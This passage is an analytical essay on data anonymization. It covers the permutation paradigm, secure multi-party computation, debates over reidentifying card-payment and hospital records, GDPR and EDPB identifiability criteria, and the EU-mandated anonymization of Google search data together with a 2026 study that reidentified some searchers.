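Domingo-Ferrer's second complaint in the keynote is that protectors have no common method they could tune to satisfy either *k*-anonymity or differential privacy. His best candidate is the *permutation paradigm*, which he developed with Krishnamurty Muralidhar. It is based on *reverse mapping*, a procedure that ranks the released values of an attribute and replaces each one with the original value of the same rank.

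| Person | Original | Released | Rank of released value | Reverse-mapped | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 22 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 33 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 52 | 5 | 50 | 2 |
| E | 50 | 41 | 4 | 40 | 1 |

Whatever method the protector used, the effect is the same as swapping A's value with B's and D's with E's, then adding a little noise. Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar argue that the protection against linking comes from the swaps, since the noise changes nobody's rank. Person C kept the middle rank and so got no protection from this attribute.

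This lets people check their own protection. A participant looks in the release for the record whose values come closest in rank to the participant's own, and the largest difference in rank between the two is the *permutation distance*. In one example, with 20 records and three attributes, the best match for one participant was off by 4, 1 and 4 ranks, so the distance was 4. A hypothetical attacker who knew the entire original data set and wanted only to match it to the release linked 5 of the 20 records correctly, found several candidates for 4 and got 11 wrong, but could not tell for certain which links were right.

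The paradigm is useful for comparing methods, but it is hardly a method itself. It measures how much one release permuted the data, whereas differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produced the release, so no amount of permutation in the output establishes a given ε. The noise is "small" only in the sense that it does not change the ranks, and multiplying every released value by 100 would not change them either. Participants also need the released data set to carry out their check, so they can do it only after the release.

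The candidate for a unified method conflicts with the first complaint in a more basic way, because permuting values requires access to at least part of the data set. Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar acknowledge that local methods "cannot guarantee a prescribed permutation amount" and may add more noise than necessary. The method therefore works best when a central controller applies it, but local anonymization is supposed to make that controller unnecessary.

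### Merging data without sharing them

The third complaint concerns controllers that want to explore their data jointly without showing them to each other. *Secure multi-party computation* is a cryptographic tool for something similar. Suppose three hospitals want the total number of patients with a disease. Each splits its own count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each hospital then adds up the three numbers it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to the total, and no hospital has seen another's count.

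Domingo-Ferrer considers this of limited use for two reasons. The parties must agree on the calculation in advance, but people exploring data choose each calculation after seeing the result of the last one. The answers are also exact, which can reveal the inputs. If five colleagues compute that their mean salary is €40,000 with a standard deviation of €10, none of them can earn more than €20 above or below the mean, so the result reveals everyone's salary almost exactly.

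The first reason is stronger, because the parties can deal with the second by adding noise to the result before anyone sees it, though this makes the result less accurate. Domingo-Ferrer later used the tool himself. Some versions of the 2020 protocol use a secure sum to count pairs of attribute values without revealing who sent them.

Local anonymization does not solve the merging problem and may well make it worse. If a patient randomizes one record for a hospital and another for an insurer, an analyst can no longer match them by their contents. An account number on both records would restore the link, but it would also let each controller identify the patient.

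### Subjects, users and controllers

In the keynote, Domingo-Ferrer calls for anonymized data that are good enough for exploration and machine learning while "empowering subjects, users and controllers". Subjects should control how their data are anonymized, users (the analysts) should get useful data, and controllers should get unified tools for joint work.

With local anonymization, unlike consent, nobody has to foresee every later use of the data, because the controller never holds the accurate answers. But in the 2020 protocols everyone applies the same probabilities to a given attribute, and the collector has to know them to recover the totals, so subjects can only accept the setting or stay out, much as with a consent form. Someone who cannot assess a privacy notice is unlikely to do better with a matrix of probabilities. In practice, people would also have to trust the randomizing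 software, which may well come from the controller.

The legal gain is uncertain too. A company that knows which customer sent a randomized "yes" still holds information about an identified person, and even inaccurate information can be personal data. To take the answers outside the GDPR, the company would probably also have to separate them from the customers' identities and make sure that nobody could reidentify the customers from the answers.

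The loss of accuracy affects analysts first. In the drug survey, the collector needs about 4.6 times as many people to match the precision of honest direct answers. The loss harms people with rare conditions more. If a condition affects 1% of people, a survey of 10,000 using direct answers would estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. With randomized response, the standard error would be 0.9 points, almost as large as the rate itself, so a study could easily miss the patients who most need research.

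## Whether real records can be made anonymous: card payments and Google searches

In January 2015 *Science* published a study of card payments by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, then at MIT, and three colleagues. It suggested that the remedy Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas would propose later that year could not work for detailed personal data. The researchers used three months of purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data contained no names or account numbers, but a code linked each customer's purchases. The researchers picked a few of a customer's purchases at random and checked whether anyone else had bought something at the same shops on the same days. Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of customers.

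The researchers then coarsened the data by merging shops into groups of 350, dates into 15-day windows and prices into broad bands. Four purchases now singled out fewer than 15% of customers, but ten still singled out more than 80%. They concluded that coarsening would probably not make such data anonymous.

### The reply from Tarragona

Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, the open version of a reply *Science* published in March 2016, argue that the study overstated the risk. The 1.1 million customers were probably only part of the country's population, so a customer who was unique in the data might match someone outside it. To reidentify even someone who is unique in the whole population, an attacker would still need another source that connects the purchases to a name. They also call the blurring naive because it used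 ranges fixed in advance and treated each attribute separately, whereas *k*-anonymity fits its groups to the actual records and considers all the attributes together.

The point about doubles matters less if the attacker already knows that the target is in the data, as a colleague who has seen her bank card might. The other two objections are sound. De Montjoye's team counted a customer as "reidentified" if only one record matched. One method was crude, but that does not show that a better one would leave the card data useful.

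The critics could not try a better method on the card data because de Montjoye's team said it could not share the data for contractual and privacy reasons. Instead, they used 3,985,166 discharge records from Californian hospitals in 2009, as they explain in *Supplementary Materials for How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2016). They treated nine attributes as quasi-identifiers, including age, postcode, hospital and length of stay. The state had already masked many rare values, so they replaced the masked values with random ones in the right overall proportions. Almost 75% of the resulting records were unique. Fixed-range blurring left 51 unique records even when it divided every attribute into two ranges. *k*-anonymity left none, and at *k* = 2 it distorted the data less than the safest blurring in their main comparison.

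*k*-anonymity leaves no unique records by definition, so the experiment could only test how much distortion this requires. The starting figure of 75% may also be too high, because filling gaps at random weakens the natural links between attributes (the correlation between age and ethnicity fell from 0.36 to 0.21) and so tends to create unusual combinations.

De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, answered that the synthetic data set "bears no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data sets". "Synthetic" is a little unfair, since only the masked values were invented, but the point about dimensions is much stronger. A hospital record has nine quasi-identifying attributes and describes one admission. A card history may contain dozens of purchases, each made in any of 10,000 shops on any of about 90 days, which gives about 900,000 combinations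 per purchase. To make whole histories *k*-anonymous, whoever anonymizes the data would have to blur them until at least *k* people shared each one.

Sánchez and colleagues call it "very rash" to release sensitive records that anyone can link to the same person, and they admit that such links would have raised the risk in the hospital data too. For data that must stay linked, they mention *k*ᵐ-anonymity, which requires only that every combination of up to *m* transactions occur at least *k* times, but they did not test it. Cutting the links would remove most of the danger, but it would also make it impossible to study how a person's spending changes over time. The comment therefore refutes the broad claim that anonymization does not work, but not de Montjoye's claim about long, linked histories.

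Domingo-Ferrer's group still holds the same view. In 2025 he, Sánchez and Muralidhar published "Anonymization did not fail". The group has since cited it to support the point that pseudonymized data are known to be unsafe. The best-known example is the search log that AOL released in 2006 with codes in place of user names. Journalists at the *New York Times* identified one searcher from her queries.

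### Identifiable by whom?

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, even a unique record is personal data only if someone could identify the person it describes by "means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology.

Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. The Court accepted that coded data can be personal for the body that holds the key and anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The board still had to tell people in advance who would receive their comments, because the data were personal for the board when it collected them.

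The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in draft on 7 July 2026, build on this judgment. The likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be "insignificant" for every person in the data set. A method of identification may not count if it is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or is against the law, unless there is evidence that people are likely to break that law. A ban in a contract does not count as a legal ban. The draft sets out three criteria:

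- *No Record Isolation.* The data contain no unique combination of attribute values that relates to a single person.
- *No Linkage.* Nobody can link a person's record to another record of the same person with high likelihood.
- *No Inference.* Nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about a person that general knowledge, or data about the wider population, would not have told them.

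Data that meet all three are anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but someone has to examine whether the failure makes a person identifiable. Anonymizing data also requires a lawful ground. The EDPB presumes that the ground for the earlier processing is sufficient if the anonymization is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes.

Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues were still working from the consultation version of the guidelines in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (November 2026). They point out that the guidelines call for tests without explaining how to design or validate them, and that a failed attempt at reidentification may only mean that the test was weak.

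The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed revising Article 4 and adding an Article 41a as part of its Digital Omnibus. Under the revised Article 4, information would not be personal for one organization merely because another could identify the person. Article 41a would let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymized data stop being personal for a given holder. MediaLaws mentions both changes in a critique of the Commission's plans for Google.

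### What Google must share

The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines. Alphabet must anonymize any personal data it shares without substantially reducing the data's usefulness.

Alphabet's first data set contained a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. According to a summary of the Commission's decision by the trade publication PPC Land, this removed 90–100% of unique queries and 30–40% of all query volume. Only one company took a licence, and it acquired just a small sample. A threshold of 30 users is bound to remove almost all unique queries, so the loss of volume is a better measure of how much data remained. But small search engines need the rare queries most, because their own users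 seldom type them.

During the proceedings Alphabet proposed a form of *k*-anonymity, with *k* = 30 for the query and *k* = 5 for the whole record. In a second version, it would have replaced rare queries with similar common ones instead of deleting them. The Commission rejected both versions in its decision of 16 July 2026, because it considered that other methods would do less harm to the usefulness of the data. It prescribed three thresholds of its own:

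- Every name, address or other identifier in a query, and every remaining word, must have appeared in queries by at least 50 signed-in users over 13 months. Once accepted, it stays on an allow list for five years.
- The query must not be longer than 95% of the distinct queries in its language in 2025, so only about the longest 5% are removed. For English the limit is 58 characters.
- At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the record's combination of language, location and type of device.

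Alphabet also removes account identifiers and the time of the search but keeps the day. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 95% of users will have the same language, location and device type as at least 29,000 people. Contracts forbid recipients from reidentifying anyone or linking the data with other data sets, and independent auditors check compliance every year. The Commission relies on the technical measures to reduce the risk of reidentification to a "residual" level, and on the contracts to make it insignificant.

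It made two assumptions that allow much more data through. The first is that only the person searching needs anonymity. If Alice searches for Bob, Bob's name can stay in the data, Desfontaines explains in a PPC Land article, which notes that he is a paid adviser on the opposite side from Google. (The GDPR still covers Bob's data in the recipient's hands.) The second is that the words of a query are not a quasi-identifier, because an attacker is unlikely to know exactly what someone typed.

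### The November 2026 study

Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, examined six months of searches, from March to August 2026, after Alphabet had applied the Commission's technical measures. These are the shares of unique items in the Irish data:

| Period | Records | Unique queries | Unique with language, location and device | Unique with the date as well |
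|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 25.7 million | 35% | 44% | 44% |
| 1 month | 897 million | 23% | 30% | 44% |
| 6 months | 4.87 billion | 18% | 24% | 44% |

So many unique records remain because the Commission's thresholds apply to each part of a query separately, so a unique query can pass if all its words are common. A rare full name can pass in the same way if the first name and surname are each common. Software is supposed to recognize full names and other identifiers as units, but it misses some, especially when people type them in unusual ways.

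The authors looked for queries in which people had revealed who they were. In the Spanish data they found 421,314 candidates and had a language model rank them, mainly by how rare the names in them were. They then compared the top 100 with public sources by hand and reidentified about a dozen people. Some of the queries also revealed health problems or other private matters. In other tests, they used recurring details to link several searches by the same person. In one case, the language and date alone were probably enough to link them. The experiments cost less than $50 in total.

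They also describe how an attacker could use fake accounts to get a rare detail about a target onto the allow list, so that the target's own searches containing that detail would pass. The Commission had considered this attack and doubted that it would be easy or would allow profiling.

The length limit is also criticized because a long query may be common and a short one unique. People write longer queries to AI search tools, so the authors expect a limit based on 2025 data to remove 10–12% of distinct queries in 2027 instead of the intended 5%. This estimate is rough because it extends a six-month trend in which the average length rose by only about half a character.

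### How much the reidentifications prove

The authors call their result "reidentification at scale" because they succeeded with more than 10% of the records they examined. But those 100 records came from the top of a list sorted to put the easiest targets first, so the 10% figure does not measure the risk to a typical user, or even to a typical person who types their own name into Google. The dozen people they reidentified amount to about 0.003% of the 421,314 records. The share that could be reidentified must be higher, since the authors stopped after 100 records, but their method cannot show how much higher.

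The uniqueness figures need the same caution, for reasons the group itself raised in 2016. The group answers its objection about samples by pointing out that Google handles about 90% of searches in the European Economic Area, so hardly anyone is missing from the data. But a query that only one person typed may still fit many other people. Someone may ask about a common drug in a phrase nobody else has used, though thousands of others take the drug. Ireland's 2.1 billion unique records amount to almost 400 per resident, and most of them probably give no hint of who typed them. The Commission's assumption about what attackers know is reasonable for such queries, but it fails when people include their own names or addresses.

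The study answers the other objection, that uniqueness is not reidentification, much better than the card study did, because it connected records to names. But it describes no check of those names against the searchers' true identities. The researchers accepted a match if they found only one person online with the right name in the right province, and another person with that name may have no online presence. This is again the problem of the double outside the sample, with the web as the sample. It probably doesn't explain all of the matches, because some of the names were rare.

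Alphabet, which opposed the Commission's measures, supplied the data and technical resources and paid the expenses. The authors disclose this, along with partial funding from public bodies, including the Commission. Whether the reidentifications happened is a matter of fact, so Alphabet's role is no reason to dismiss them, but outsiders will find it hard to check them. In 2016 the group complained that nobody could reproduce the card study without the data. The search data are confidential too, and rivals that receive them must promise not to attempt reidentification.

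A low reidentification rate is not enough to make the Commission's method legally adequate. Under the EDPB's draft, an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large data set. The Commission uses a looser test, taken from an expert report it commissioned. Under that test, the risk is too high if an attacker could probably find a chosen person's searches, could probably name the author of a random record, or could identify a large number of users by fairly simple methods. The Commission knew that Alphabet's own tests had reidentified people, and replied that this had not happened "at scale".

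The Commission's best defence is that anonymity depends on who holds the data. Only audited search companies will receive the data, and the Commission's joint draft guidelines with the EDPB allow contracts to reduce the remaining risk. But the EDPB counts rogue employees and cybercriminals among possible attackers and says contracts are not enough by themselves. An attack that costs less than $50 is also hard to describe as disproportionate effort. The study's claim that the law rules out every certain reidentification is too strong, since the EDPB requires only that the likelihood of reidentification be insignificant. Even so, the study makes a strong case that some of these records are still personal data.

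The European Commission published its reasons before the study appeared. It says it will review the measures every two years and can reopen the case earlier if new tests, including independent ones, show a material change in the facts.

### Whether k-anonymity would do better

Sánchez and colleagues present applying *k*-anonymity to the whole record, both query and metadata, as the natural solution. This would have removed the records they exploited, provided that the threshold counted different users rather than repeated searches by one person. But they did not apply it to the Google data or measure how useful the resulting data would be.

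Their own table gives an idea of how much data would be lost. To reach *k* = 2 by deletion, Alphabet would have to remove at least the records that are unique when the date is included, which make up 44% of what the Commission's measures let through. With *k* = 5 it would lose more. Ignoring the date reduces the minimum loss to 24%, but a record could then be the only one of its kind on its day. Replacing rare queries with similar common ones would preserve more records, but a rival would no longer see what people had actually typed.

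The data also arrive in daily batches for up to five years, and Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez concede that repeated releases weaken *k*-anonymity. The problem is smaller for search data without user codes, because an attacker cannot easily tell which records in different batches belong to the same person. But PPC Land reports that the Commission's decision provides for "mini-sessions" of up to three linked queries. Three linked queries are much more likely to be unique than one, just as several purchases single out a customer more easily than one.

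Fake accounts could be of some use against *k*-anonymity, contrary to the study's claim that they would be useless because an attacker would have to enter the whole query and would get back only what they had put in. An attacker who enters a guessed query from *k* − 1 accounts and then sees it released learns that someone else entered it too. If the query contains the target's name, that may be all the attacker wanted to know. Guessing the exact words and metadata is difficult, so this leak is much smaller than the ones reported in the study, but it means *k*-anonymity does not protect everyone in all circumstances.

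De Montjoye and Pentland doubted in 2016 that big data sets could be both anonymized "and of general use". Alphabet's first data set comes closest to testing this on real searches. Its threshold of 30 users kept 60–70% of the query volume. Almost no one wanted the data, although rivals also objected to its price, age and lack of detail.
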